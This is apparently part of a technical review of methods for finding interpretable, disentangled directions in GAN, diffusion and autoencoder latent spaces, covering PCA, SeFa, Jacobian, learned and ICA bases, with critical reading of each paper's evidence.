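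The covariance of $y$ in this calculation is $AA^\top$, which stays the same if the image category affects only $b$. That would explain why Härkönen and colleagues found identical components for different categories in the cases they tested. The components' visual effects sometimes differed between categories. One component controlled zoom in every category tested, but another made images bluer, which could suggest winter in some categories and night in others.

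### Layout first, details later

In all the models the researchers explored, only about the first 20 components made large changes to layout or viewpoint. Later components changed the background, the appearance of objects and fine details. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance in W, and the first 200 account for 92.5%. When they discarded all but the first 100, the faces kept nearly all their overall features. The other 412 components made small adjustments to shape and tone.

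Härkönen and colleagues also tested whether the leading components separate pose from appearance. In a model of cats, they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background varied. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest had the opposite effect. Eight random directions gave no such separation, since almost everything else still changed when they were fixed and almost nothing changed when they were randomised.

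Part of this contrast comes from differences in variance. Eight random directions account for 8/512 of the variance on average, or about 1.6%, so they might have little effect regardless of what they represent. A stricter control would use other directions that together account for as much variance as the first eight components. But variance alone doesn't explain why the leading components changed the pose but not the appearance, so the cat experiment is still evidence of separation.

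PCA separates geometry from style less clearly for faces. In datasets of aligned images, the first few components often change both. The only large geometric changes in the face model are rotations, which appear in the first three components. PCA finds no sideways shifts because the training photographs are carefully aligned.

Härkönen and colleagues also checked whether the coordinates are independent, which PCA does not guarantee. The mutual information between two coordinates was at most 0.3 bits, while single coordinates had entropies of 6.9 to 8.7 bits. The researchers conclude that the components are very nearly independent.

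This comparison may understate the dependence. The entropies depend heavily on the number of bins (1,000 per coordinate here), and finer bins would raise them without making the coordinates more independent. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.58 also share 0.3 bits of information. But spreading a million samples over a million joint bins inflates the estimate of shared information, so the true dependence may be weaker.

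Even if the PCA coordinates were completely independent, that would not show that the components match the factors. Each coordinate's distribution looks almost Gaussian, and the PCA coordinates of jointly Gaussian data are independent whatever they represent.

### Mixed components and hand-picked layers

The first component of the face model changes apparent gender and fairly little else. The second turns the head and changes apparent gender at the same time. StyleGAN gives each layer of the generator its own copy of $w$, so an edit can apply to only some layers, and Härkönen and colleagues use this to separate the two effects. Applying the second component to only the first three layers gives a relatively pure head rotation. The fifth component changes age, hairstyle and lighting, but restricting it to later layers changes the lighting with less effect on age and hairstyle.

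Someone has to choose these layers by looking at the results. The face model has 18 layer inputs, so each component has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, and the first 100 components have 17,100 in total. A clean edit found among so many can be useful to an artist, but it is weaker evidence about the component itself. Editing only some layers also leaves W, where every layer receives the same vector.

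Some edits still change several properties at once, even when they are applied only to chosen layers. Making a car look sportier also puts it on an open road, while making it look more family-oriented puts it in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the usual backgrounds in car advertisements. Rotating a dog often opens its mouth, and the gender edit, at one extreme, tends to place the person in front of a microphone. PCA is unlikely to give two properties separate directions if they nearly always occur together in the training images.

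The same direction can also have different effects on different images. An edit labelled "wrinkles" ages adult faces but does almost nothing to a child's. Makeup edits work on female-presenting faces but have little or no effect on male-presenting ones. Two components that roughly control masculinity and age combine freely, except that the model does not generate a masculine-looking young boy. Härkönen and colleagues treat such failures as signs of biases the generator may have learned, which would otherwise be hard to find.

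Most of the evidence for these findings is visual. People moved the sliders, judged the effects and assigned the labels afterwards. To compare PCA with supervised methods, which learn each direction from labelled images, the researchers searched by hand for PCA edits that looked like the supervised ones. They found close matches for several, though the PCA edits tended to be slightly more entangled. According to the meta-review from the NeurIPS conference, some reviewers doubted whether PCA directions were the right choice. The conference accepted the paper because the directions were reasonable and worked in practice.

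### Directions from weights and Jacobians

PCA on samples finds the directions in which latent codes vary most. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, a method that instead finds the directions to which the generator responds most strongly. SeFa needs only the generator's weights.

SeFa starts with a layer that acts directly on the latent code, $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes the layer's output by $\alpha An$, regardless of the starting code. SeFa therefore looks for the unit vector $n$ that makes $\|An\|^2$ as large as possible. The solutions are eigenvectors of $A^\top A$:

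$$A^\top A\, n = \lambda n.$$

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes the output most, and each later one has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to those before it. In StyleGAN, $A$ is the transformation from $w$ to the numbers that control a layer's style. Stacking the matrices for several layers makes it possible to find directions that affect all of them. The calculation takes less than a second for one model.

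*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights. For a single linear layer with an uncorrelated, equal-variance input, SeFa gives the same directions as GANSpace's method for BigGAN, apart from scale. The vector $u_k = A^\top v_k/\lambda_k$ from the earlier calculation is an eigenvector of $A^\top A$.

PCA and SeFa can rank the same directions in StyleGAN's W space differently. Suppose $w$ has a standard deviation of 2 along a pose axis and 1 along a lighting axis, while the next layer multiplies pose by 1 and lighting by 3. PCA ranks pose first because it uses only the variance of $w$, which is 4 for pose and 1 for lighting. SeFa ranks lighting first because it uses only the layer's squared effect, which is 9 for lighting and 1 for pose.

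The weights of one layer also don't capture the effect of later layers. The Jacobian $J$ of the whole generator does, but only near one latent code. Its leading right singular vector is the direction in which a small step changes the image most.

| Method | Quantity that the first direction maximises | Same directions for every image? |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on latent codes | Variance of the codes along $v$ | Yes |
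| SeFa | Change in a layer's output, $\lVert Av\rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Jacobian | Change in the image near one code, $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$ | No |

All three methods compute the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, so SeFa and the Jacobian method share PCA's problems with non-orthogonal factors and tied eigenvalues. A large change in pixels also may not matter much to a viewer. For example, a slight change in brightness alters every pixel, while closing a person's eyes alters only a few.

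Shen and Zhou tested how often people could interpret SeFa's directions. Ten annotators judged the top 50 directions for each group of layers in five models. For the earliest layers of an anime-face model, only 12 directions had obvious effects, and all 12 were meaningful. For the later layers of a street-scene model, 36 had obvious effects but only 15 were meaningful. (The published caption gives these two counts in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since a direction without an obvious effect could hardly be meaningful.)

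SeFa failed to find a direction for eyeglasses on a face model. Moving along its closest candidate changed a classifier's gender score by 0.55, age score by 0.46 and eyeglasses score by only 0.09, the same changes as for SeFa's gender direction. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large enough variation to meet SeFa's objective. PCA can similarly miss a factor that accounts for little of the variance in the latent codes.

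### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model's starting noise determines the image if the later steps are deterministic, but editing that noise tends to distort the result. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, instead studied activations inside the denoising network. They used U-Nets, which compress an image through a series of layers and then expand it again, and named the activations at the narrowest point h-space. Because the network runs once per denoising step, a point in h-space consists of one activation $h_t$ for every step $t$.

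Editing these activations shifts the model's noise prediction, which the model uses at each step both to estimate the clean image and to put back some of the noise for the next step. Kwon and colleagues prove that if an edit shifts the prediction in both places, the two effects nearly cancel. Their method, Asyrp, therefore changes only the estimate of the clean image.

Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift in h-space has the same effect on different images, that scaling or reversing a shift scales or reverses its effect, and that shifts for several attributes can be added together. These are the properties a useful direction should have. However, the researchers found the shifts with text prompts, not PCA, using CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to push a face towards a description such as "smiling face". In most experiments, a small network computed a separate shift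 for each image, so many of the results do not test a single fixed direction.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues applied PCA to h-space in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). They generated many faces, saved the activations, and computed the principal components separately at each step. An editing direction combines the $j$-th component from every step. This assumes that the components keep the same order and sign between steps, which PCA does not guarantee. Haas and colleagues also found that they could edit without Asyrp, although it makes the effects stronger.

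Some of the components controlled pose, gender, age and smiling. Steps of the same length in random directions changed the image only slightly, and larger ones quickly degraded it. As in the GANSpace experiment, the random directions presumably carried much less variance than the leading components, so the comparison mainly shows that PCA finds directions that strongly affect the model's output. It doesn't show that each direction affects only one factor.

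PCA found mostly global changes. The smile was the only local change the researchers observed, and they found no direction that closed the eyes, for example. To find local edits, they used the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to $h_t$. This matrix would have more than six billion entries for their model, so they computed its leading singular vectors by repeated multiplication without storing it. The resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. A user could also mark a region of the image and search for the directions that changed it most.

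Although each Jacobian came from a single image, its directions often had similar effects on other faces. But the method finds a new set of directions at every denoising step, so there are many more to inspect.

Both methods worked best on faces. On models trained on churches and bedrooms, the directions changed the images but were harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues attribute the difference to the alignment of images in face datasets. H-space also leaves out part of the image. When the researchers swapped the h-space activations of two samples, gender and other high-level features were swapped too, but the backgrounds were not.

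Directions in h-space can be entangled even when they are found using labels. Haas and colleagues computed directions from the average difference between images with and without an attribute, then measured each edit's effects with CLIP. Their direction for glasses raised the glasses score by 0.32 but changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. Removing the parts that overlapped with the directions for other attributes reduced these side effects to 0.13 and 0.07, while the effect on glasses rose to 0.38. But the side effect on hats increased from 0.14 to 0.36, so making two directions perpendicular doesn't guarantee that their visual effects are separate.

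Learned directions have the same problem. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) trained a set of directions and found that many mixed several factors, such as one that changed both the thickness and width of handwritten digits. The paper shows examples only of directions that are approximately disentangled, so the examples do not indicate how common such directions are.

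In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) looked for changes to the noisy image itself that have large effects on the network's internal features, and used these changes as a local basis for editing. An earlier preprint, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), calls the space of noisy images "a warped space", which suggests that one straight direction may not suit every image.

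High variance in a U-Net's activations may also have little to do with the picture's content. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt found that features in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, encode position within the image. They also found artefacts in the corners and activations with abnormally large norms. PCA gives large values extra weight because variance depends on squared distances, so these anomalies could affect its leading components.

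### Recent text-to-image generators

Some newer image generators, such as Flux Schnell, use transformers instead of U-Nets and have no comparable bottleneck. Methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore look for directions elsewhere.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from the variety of images that a model generates from one prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate about 5,000 images from a prompt such as "picture of a monster", using different random starts.
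2. Convert the images into CLIP vectors and apply PCA to those vectors.
3. For each component, train a small addition to the generator's weights, called an adapter, that moves the images in that direction in CLIP's space.

Each adapter then works as a slider. In a test with SDXL-DMD, a fast text-to-image model, users compared the model's ordinary images with images made using random combinations of three sliders. They chose the slider images as more diverse in 72.4% of comparisons and as more useful in 66.0%. Gandikota and colleagues used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the sliders from pairs of images.

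PCA describes how the generator's images vary in CLIP's representation, so the choice of CLIP can affect which properties seem important. The generator's internal space may have no corresponding direction, since the third step trains new weights to produce the effect. PCA guarantees that the targets are perpendicular in CLIP's space, but a target can still combine two properties, such as a monster's colour and size. Gandikota and colleagues go further and say that PCA guarantees semantically orthogonal controls. Their user study measured diversity and usefulness, not whether each slider changed only one thing.

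Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, find directions in the generator's own input for text. A text-to-image model converts each token of the prompt into a vector called an embedding. For a prompt such as "A picture of an elf", ELROND compares two generated images, adds noise to the first, and asks how a small change to the embedding for "elf" would move the model's estimate of the clean image towards the second. The answer is a gradient:

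$$g = 2J^\top (f - x),$$

where $f$ is the current estimate, $x$ is the second image in the model's compressed form, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the estimate with respect to the embedding. Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 such gradients and apply PCA, or train a sparse autoencoder on them. To edit an image, they add one of the resulting directions to the embedding.

ELROND combines ideas from the sampling and Jacobian methods. If $J$ were the same for every pair, the covariance of the gradients would be $4J^\top S J$, where $S$ is the covariance of the differences $f - x$. A leading component would then reflect both how strongly the embedding affects the image and how the generated images differ, while a Jacobian alone captures only the embedding's effect.

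Skierś and colleagues tested ELROND on a small model with known factors. The model draws a square, triangle or circle of varying size, colour and position. The shape determines how many attributes can be adjusted, so the true subspace has three dimensions for squares, four for triangles and six for circles. PCA on the gradients recovered most of each subspace, with recall between 0.94 and 0.97. Precision was 0.96 for squares and 0.94 for triangles but only 0.73 for circles, where the recovered subspace included more irrelevant variation.

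These scores apply to the whole subspace, so rotating the components within it would leave recall and precision unchanged, even if every component then mixed size, colour and position. The test therefore supports the claim that ELROND finds the relevant subspace, but not that its individual PCA directions are disentangled. The researchers also ran the method on SDXL and Flux Schnell, where nobody knows the true subspace.

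Finding an influential direction in a diffusion model is easier than interpreting it. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that PCA and Jacobian methods still rely on people to inspect and label the directions, which makes large-scale analysis difficult. An AI labeller can reduce the work, but a label that seems to fit a few image pairs may not describe the direction's effect on other images.

### An autoencoder with PCA built in

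Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, make PCA part of the model instead of applying it afterwards. An encoder turns an image into features $h$, a PCA layer projects them onto $Q$ components, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the result:

$$\hat{h} = CC^\top (h - \mu) + \mu.$$

The columns of $C$ are the components and $\mu$ is the mean of the features. Oja's rule, an online form of PCA, updates the components as the features change during training. Despite its name, PCA-VAE has no random latent distribution and no penalty on the distance from a Gaussian. It is trained only to reduce reconstruction error, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether it can generate new images.

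Lu and colleagues write that PCA's orthogonal directions capture "statistically independent variance components". However, PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which doesn't make them independent.

Lu and colleagues also say that PCA-VAE sorts its coordinates by information content, but PCA sorts them by variance, which depends on the scale the encoder uses. The decoder can undo a change of scale and leave the reconstructions the same, so the training objective does not determine which properties come first.

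The evidence for interpretability comes from a version of the model that encodes a whole face as one vector. Lu and colleagues varied the vector's first five coordinates for a single face that the model had not seen in training. In order, the coordinates changed the illumination, head pose, masculine or feminine appearance, facial shading and amount of hair. These are recognisable controls, but a test on one face can't establish that they work consistently, and the paper includes no disentanglement scores. It also doesn't compare the model with an ordinary autoencoder that has PCA applied after training, which would show whether building PCA into training helps.

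Later components separated attributes less cleanly. Moving the eighth one way made the face sadder and more masculine, and moving it the other way often made the face smile and look more feminine. The tenth linked sunglasses and a confident pose with masculine features. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that complete disentanglement is not guaranteed, and attribute these mixtures to properties that occur together in the training data.

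The reconstruction results do not show much about PCA either. In the main comparison, the model divides its features into a 16 × 16 grid and keeps all the components. With a complete basis, $CC^\top$ is the identity matrix, so the PCA layer returns its input unchanged. The good reconstructions in that comparison therefore come from the encoder and decoder.

The paper also claims that PCA-VAE needs 10 to 100 times fewer bits than vector-quantised models, which store each grid cell as an entry in a codebook. The paper's formula doesn't support this claim in general. A codebook with 8,912 entries needs about 13.1 bits per cell, or roughly 3,360 bits for a 16 × 16 grid. PCA-VAE stores each coordinate as a 32-bit number, so one component on an 8 × 8 grid takes 2,048 bits, and two take more than the vector-quantised code. The version in the main comparison keeps 256 components in each of 256 cells,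 which takes about 2.1 million bits, or more than 600 times as many as the vector-quantised code.

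## Do other linear bases do better than PCA?

Several other linear bases score higher than PCA when the true factors are known, but the ranking depends on the dataset and the metric. PCA picks directions by variance, and a high-variance direction may change several properties at once. The alternatives use other criteria, such as whether a second network can tell the resulting edits apart or whether the coordinates are independent.

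### Edits that a second network can distinguish

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, proposed to learn the directions while keeping the generator $G$ fixed. Training adjusts a matrix whose columns $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the candidate directions, along with a second network that compares pairs of images. Each training step has three parts:

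1. Draw a random latent vector $z$, a direction number $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
2. Generate one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon a_k$.
3. Have the second network estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from the two images.

Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + \lambda\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|\,\big],$$

where $L_{cl}$ penalises wrong guesses of the direction number and $\lambda$ is 0.25. If two directions both mix pose with lighting, the network may confuse them, so making their effects more distinct lowers the loss. The second term blocks a shortcut, because a direction is also easy to recognise if it turns every face into the same face. The columns need a fixed length for a similar reason. Without it, they often grew so long that a single step made nearly all the images alike.

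Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged the directions, accepting one if it had the same effect on different images and changed a single property that was easy to understand. On handwritten digits, they accepted learned directions in 47% of judgements, random directions in 6%, and latent axes in none. The advantage nearly disappeared on celebrity faces, where learned directions got 30% and random ones 29%, and on BigGAN, where learned directions got 69% and latent axes 66%. The study didn't compare the learned directions with PCA.

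Its results also show that distinguishable edits need not be interpretable. On anime faces, a network identified random directions with 85% accuracy, but the judges accepted none of them. In BigGAN, increasing the number of learned directions from 15 to 120 lowered accuracy from 99% to 85% but raised the approval rate from 30% to 69%. The network can tell a few directions apart even if each one changes several properties, but when there are many, some become duplicates.

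One BigGAN direction turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the background pixels in generated images, then trained another network on those labels to find the main object in real photographs. The network was competitive with other methods that used the same amount of labelled data. This result is better evidence than a row of attractive examples because the direction had to work on many images for the labels to be useful.

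*Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs* (Sreelatha, Kappiyath and Sumitra, 2022) refines existing directions. It adds two random mixtures of all the directions separately to the same latent vector and generates an image from each. A network then predicts, for each direction, which image received more of it. Training alternates between improving this network and adjusting the directions.

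In a face generator, SeFa's gender direction changed a classifier's age score by 0.76 and its gender score by only 0.63. After refinement, the effect on age fell to 0.06 and the effect on gender stayed the same. Refinement also produced a direction for glasses, which SeFa had failed to find, although this direction changed the glasses score by just 0.20. On Shapes3D, refinement raised the average MIG by about 105% when it started from SeFa's directions and by 50% when it started from Voynov and Babenko's. The results depend on the range of step sizes. Sreelatha and colleagues found that too narrow a range restricts the directions, while too wide a range leaves them entangled.

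### Contrast between image changes

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, introduced DisCo, which learns directions and an image encoder together. If $E$ is the encoder, DisCo describes the effect of a step along direction $d$ by

$$v = \big|\,E(G(z + \varepsilon a_d)) - E(G(z))\,\big|.$$

Training pulls together the vectors $v$ that come from the same direction and pushes apart those that come from different directions, so each direction has to change different images in a similar way. A penalty also encourages each edit to change only one coordinate of the encoder's output, and a rule stops training from separating two directions whose effects are almost identical.

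The additions account for most of DisCo's alignment with the coordinate axes. On Shapes3D, the contrast between directions alone gave a DCI disentanglement score of 0.632 but a MIG of only 0.134. Using both additions raised these scores to 0.730 and 0.547.

The objective doesn't rule out mixed directions, because an edit that changes only wall colour can also be distinguished from one that changes wall colour and camera angle together. Ren and colleagues suggest that mixed directions are harder to group because their effects vary more across the latent space. A step may turn the camera by 10 degrees in one place and 5 in another, while the wall colour changes at its own rate. A fixed mixture of the two directions then combines the changes in different proportions for different images. In their test, the training loss was 0.550 with separate directions and 0.725 with mixtures. When they allowed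 the mixtures to change, the loss fell to 0.526 and the directions separated.

DisCo also depends on a small encoder. When the researchers replaced it with a network about six times as large, MIG fell from 0.562 to 0.03. They explain that a powerful encoder can distinguish even mixed directions, so training doesn't force them to separate. But such an encoder should also reach a low loss, and the larger network's loss was 0.725, compared with 0.550 for the small one, so it may just have trained badly.

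### Directions fitted to labels

Labels give a direct way to find a chosen property. InterFaceGAN is a well-known example, and Voynov and Babenko describe how it works. Classifiers trained on labelled celebrity photographs assign attributes to generated faces. The method then finds a hyperplane in latent space,

$$n^\top z + b = 0,$$

that separates, for example, the smiling faces from the others. The vector $n$, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane, becomes the smile direction.

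This method finds the direction that best separates two groups of latent vectors, so researchers know from the start which property the direction is meant to capture. But it can find only the properties they think to label, and it edits a property by moving along the same direction it uses to detect it. In a skewed code like the one in the first section, editing pose this way would also change the lighting.

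Directions fitted with labels can still work well. Ren and colleagues used InterFaceGAN to find directions for floor colour and background colour in a GAN trained on Shapes3D. Each direction changed only its own colour, as measured by a network trained on the true factor values. The generator so has separate linear directions for at least these two factors, which affect different parts of the image. An unsupervised method that fails on such factors has missed directions that exist.

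A second set of measurements can take the place of labels for individual properties. Buenfil and Lila (2026), in *A Correlation Analysis Approach to Finding Interpretable Latent Representations*, build on canonical correlation analysis, which takes two kinds of data about the same subjects, $x$ and $y$, and finds the weighted sums that are most strongly correlated:

$$\max_{a,\,b}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(a^\top x,\; b^\top y\big).$$

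In their version, $x$ might be a brain image and $y$ a list of demographic, psychometric and behavioural measurements. They replace $a^\top x$ with a nonlinear latent coordinate of the image, and keep $b^\top y$ as a weighted sum of only a few measurements. A coordinate might then correspond to a combination of age and one test score. The method also orders the coordinates by how interpretable they are in terms of the measurements.

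Only the measurement side is linear, so this method trains a new model rather than finding a linear basis for an existing one. Buenfil and Lila prove that their problem has solutions and connect it to conditional VAEs, whose encoding depends on extra information about each example. The meaning of a coordinate depends on what researchers chose to measure. If age and reaction time rise together in the study's subjects, one coordinate may represent both, and there is no list of true factors for brain images that researchers could use to detect the mixture.

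### Scores on known factors

Comparing post-hoc bases with VAEs on MIG or DCI requires some way to turn an image into coordinates, which a GAN doesn't provide. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, solve this by training an encoder on generated images. For each latent vector $w$, they compute its coordinates along $k$ orthonormal directions, the columns of a matrix $N$. The encoder $E$ then learns to predict those coordinates from the image by minimising

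$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|E(G(w)) - N^\top w\big\|^2.$$

After training, the encoder can process images from Shapes3D or another dataset with known factors. The score therefore depends on the GAN and the encoder as well as the directions.

Khrulkov and colleagues applied this procedure to PCA, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's directions and their own method, which uses singular vectors of the Jacobian at an intermediate layer of the generator. They reported results on par with the best models trained to disentangle. Later the same year, Ren and colleagues tested the methods with the same procedure and wrote that none of them could outperform such models. The table shows Ren and colleagues' average scores for MIG and DCI disentanglement, in that order. InfoGAN-CR is a GAN trained to disentangle.

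| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Directions from an ordinary GAN* | | | |
| PCA | 0.136 / 0.209 | 0.121 / 0.284 | 0.163 / 0.229 |
| Weight singular vectors (SeFa) | 0.083 / 0.243 | 0.307 / 0.525 | 0.183 / 0.318 |
| Jacobian singular vectors | 0.118 / 0.222 | 0.356 / 0.513 | 0.093 / 0.248 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.086 / 0.216 | 0.168 / 0.380 | 0.097 / 0.196 |
| DisCo | 0.179 / 0.271 | 0.512 / 0.708 | 0.222 / 0.292 |
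| *Models trained to disentangle* | | | |
| FactorVAE | 0.142 / 0.161 | 0.434 / 0.611 | 0.099 / 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.080 / 0.140 | 0.406 / 0.613 | 0.114 / 0.237 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.011 / 0.020 | 0.297 / 0.478 | 0.163 / 0.241 |

The results on Shapes3D support Ren and colleagues' statement, since both VAEs beat all four older post-hoc methods. The results on the other two datasets contradict it. On Cars3D, every post-hoc method has a higher DCI than every model trained to disentangle. On MPI3D, the weight singular vectors have the highest DCI of any method, ahead of DisCo. PCA comes last on Shapes3D, but on Cars3D it has a higher MIG than any post-hoc method except DisCo.

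The order changes again on the FactorVAE score. PCA is the best method on Cars3D, with 0.932. The weight singular vectors lead on Shapes3D, with 0.951 against DisCo's 0.877, and on MPI3D, with 0.523 against 0.371. Results also vary a good deal between runs. On Shapes3D, the weight singular vectors have a mean MIG of 0.307 with a standard deviation of 0.124.

DisCo's lead in the table may not come from its directions alone. Its encoder has 32 outputs and is trained with a penalty that favours changing one coordinate per edit, while the other post-hoc methods use ten directions each and train their encoders only to reproduce the linear coordinates. PCA also loses any factor that falls outside its ten leading components.

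Ren and colleagues tested the directions themselves on faces, using a score that measures how well an edit changes one attribute and preserves others. Averaged over four attributes, DisCo scored 0.591 and Voynov and Babenko's directions 0.549. PCA scored 0.517, the lowest of the five methods, though not by much. For the attribute "young", however, Voynov and Babenko's directions scored 0.627 and DisCo 0.516.

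Both groups included their own method in the comparison. Ren and colleagues also studied DisCo's design choices on Shapes3D, where they could use the labels to measure which choices worked. For example, MIG rose from 0.157 to 0.547 when they raised the similarity threshold for treating two directions as duplicates from 0.7 to 0.95. Someone using DisCo on unlabelled photographs would have to set the threshold without being able to check it this way.

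### ICA in place of PCA

ICA needs non-Gaussian factors, and StyleGAN's W space may not have them. Its PCA coordinates look almost Gaussian. This could be because each coordinate is a sum of many non-Gaussian factors, which ICA could separate, or because the factors themselves are close to Gaussian, in which case ICA could not separate them.

In a short workshop-style study, *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in the GANSpace procedure. From looking at the edits, they concluded that ICA with 100 components gave more varied and less entangled controls, including directions for weight, brightness and background that they did not find with PCA.

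Their numerical evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from an image classifier. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. They generated 1,000 images, applied a random edit to each and compared the edited images with the originals. For StyleGAN2, the FID was 25.26 with 500 PCA components, 25.48 with 20 ICA components and 20.13 with 100 ICA components. On a smaller GAN, PCA and ICA scored almost the same.

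This distance can't measure disentanglement. An edit that does nothing would get a perfect score, and a weak edit that mixes five properties could score better than a strong one that changes only the pose. The lower distance for 100 ICA components could mean that those edits were smaller. Palaev and colleagues also used different numbers of components for the two methods, so even the comparison of image similarity is hard to interpret.

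### ICA on autoencoders

The 2026 experiments by Nelson and colleagues provide better evidence about ICA because some use known factors. They first tested their theory's prediction that ICA makes representations more reproducible. For pairs of models with the same design and training data, they measured the average distance between the two representations of the same input, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

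For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the distance was 0.219 after matching individual coordinates and 0.150 after the best rigid alignment. ICA reduced it to 0.202, which is 25% of the improvement from rigid alignment. That share was 40% for a pair of image classifiers, and 59% and 38% for two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Rigid alignment had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to matched examples from both models. ICA finds its axes in each model separately and needs matched examples only to settle their order and signs.

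They then trained ordinary autoencoders on four datasets with known factors and applied ICA to the latent vectors. Falcor3D contains rendered images of a living room, and Isaac3D contains rendered images of a kitchen. The table gives InfoMEC's modularity score, which is high when each coordinate encodes only one factor.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
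| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

ICA greatly improved the autoencoder on three of the datasets, without changing how it was trained. Those autoencoders had evidently separated the factors roughly linearly, but along the wrong axes. On MPI3D's real photographs, ICA made almost no difference. With ICA, the autoencoder beats the β-VAE on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from Shapes3D.

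Compactness, which is high when each factor occupies only one coordinate, rose from 0.25 to 0.40 on average but stayed below the β-VAE's 0.55. One likely reason is that the autoencoders had twice as many coordinates as factors. The β-VAE's training objective includes a penalty that switches off spare coordinates, and ICA has no such penalty.

The paper calls these results state-of-the-art disentanglement, which is true only when excluding models with discrete codes. In its appendix, the quantised autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues had higher modularity than ICA on all four datasets, scoring 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.61 on MPI3D.

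The scores are also a best case, because Nelson and colleagues followed an earlier protocol that uses the true factors to choose among trained models, and they picked the training step with the highest average modularity. ICA uses no labels, but this selection requires them. They quoted the β-VAE scores from the earlier study, which used five random starts per setting instead of three. They didn't apply PCA to the same autoencoders, so the experiment shows that ICA beats the original axes but not whether it beats principal components.

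Nelson and colleagues' last experiment does compare ICA with PCA, on a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists disable a gene in some of the cells and look for a visible effect. Differences between plates, laboratories and microscopes can hide that effect. The researchers trained classifiers on the model's coordinates to distinguish treated from untreated cells, and tested them on plates not used in training.

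They also measured how strongly the useful information is concentrated in a few coordinates. This "concentration" is the proportional improvement in accuracy from using the most important 25% of coordinates instead of the remaining 75%. Accuracy here is AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a treated sample higher than an untreated one. The AUROC column below shows the average over the six genes tested.

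| Coordinates | Concentration | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.163 | 0.69 |
| Whitened, random rotation | 0.287 | 0.70 |
| Whitened, principal axes | 0.332 | 0.72 |
| Whitened, ICA axes | 0.386 | 0.73 |

Rotating whitened data leaves it white, so the last three rows differ only in their axes. With ICA axes, concentration rises from 0.163 to 0.386. Random axes produce more than half of that rise, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding good axes. The choice of axes still matters, because principal axes add 0.045 to the random result and ICA axes add 0.099.

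ICA also gave a higher AUROC than the principal axes for all six genes, with gains of 0.004 to 0.025. Since the test plates were new, the improvement suggests that the classifiers relied less on differences between plates. The experiment doesn't show that any coordinate represents a single biological process. Concentration measures where the information about the treatment lies, and the other coordinates could contain plate differences, unrelated biology or both.

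## What if the factors are not straight lines?

If a factor follows a curve in latent space, a linear basis spreads it over several coordinates, none of which matches the factor on its own. PCA, ICA and the learned directions of the previous section all have this weakness because they describe each factor by one fixed direction. Several factors in language models appear to follow curves. The best-known example is the days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle. Researchers disagree about whether the points between the days represent anything and, if so, what.

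### One angle, two components

Take again the head that can turn through a full circle, with its angle $\theta$ stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and let every angle be equally likely. The two coordinates each have variance 1/2, and their covariance is zero:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two eigenvalues are equal, so PCA can return any two perpendicular axes in the plane. Each component carries half the variance, and neither gives the angle on its own. If the first axis is the cosine, for example, a value of 0.5 fits both 60° and 300°. Someone who looked at the components one at a time would conclude that the network stores two equally important factors instead of one.

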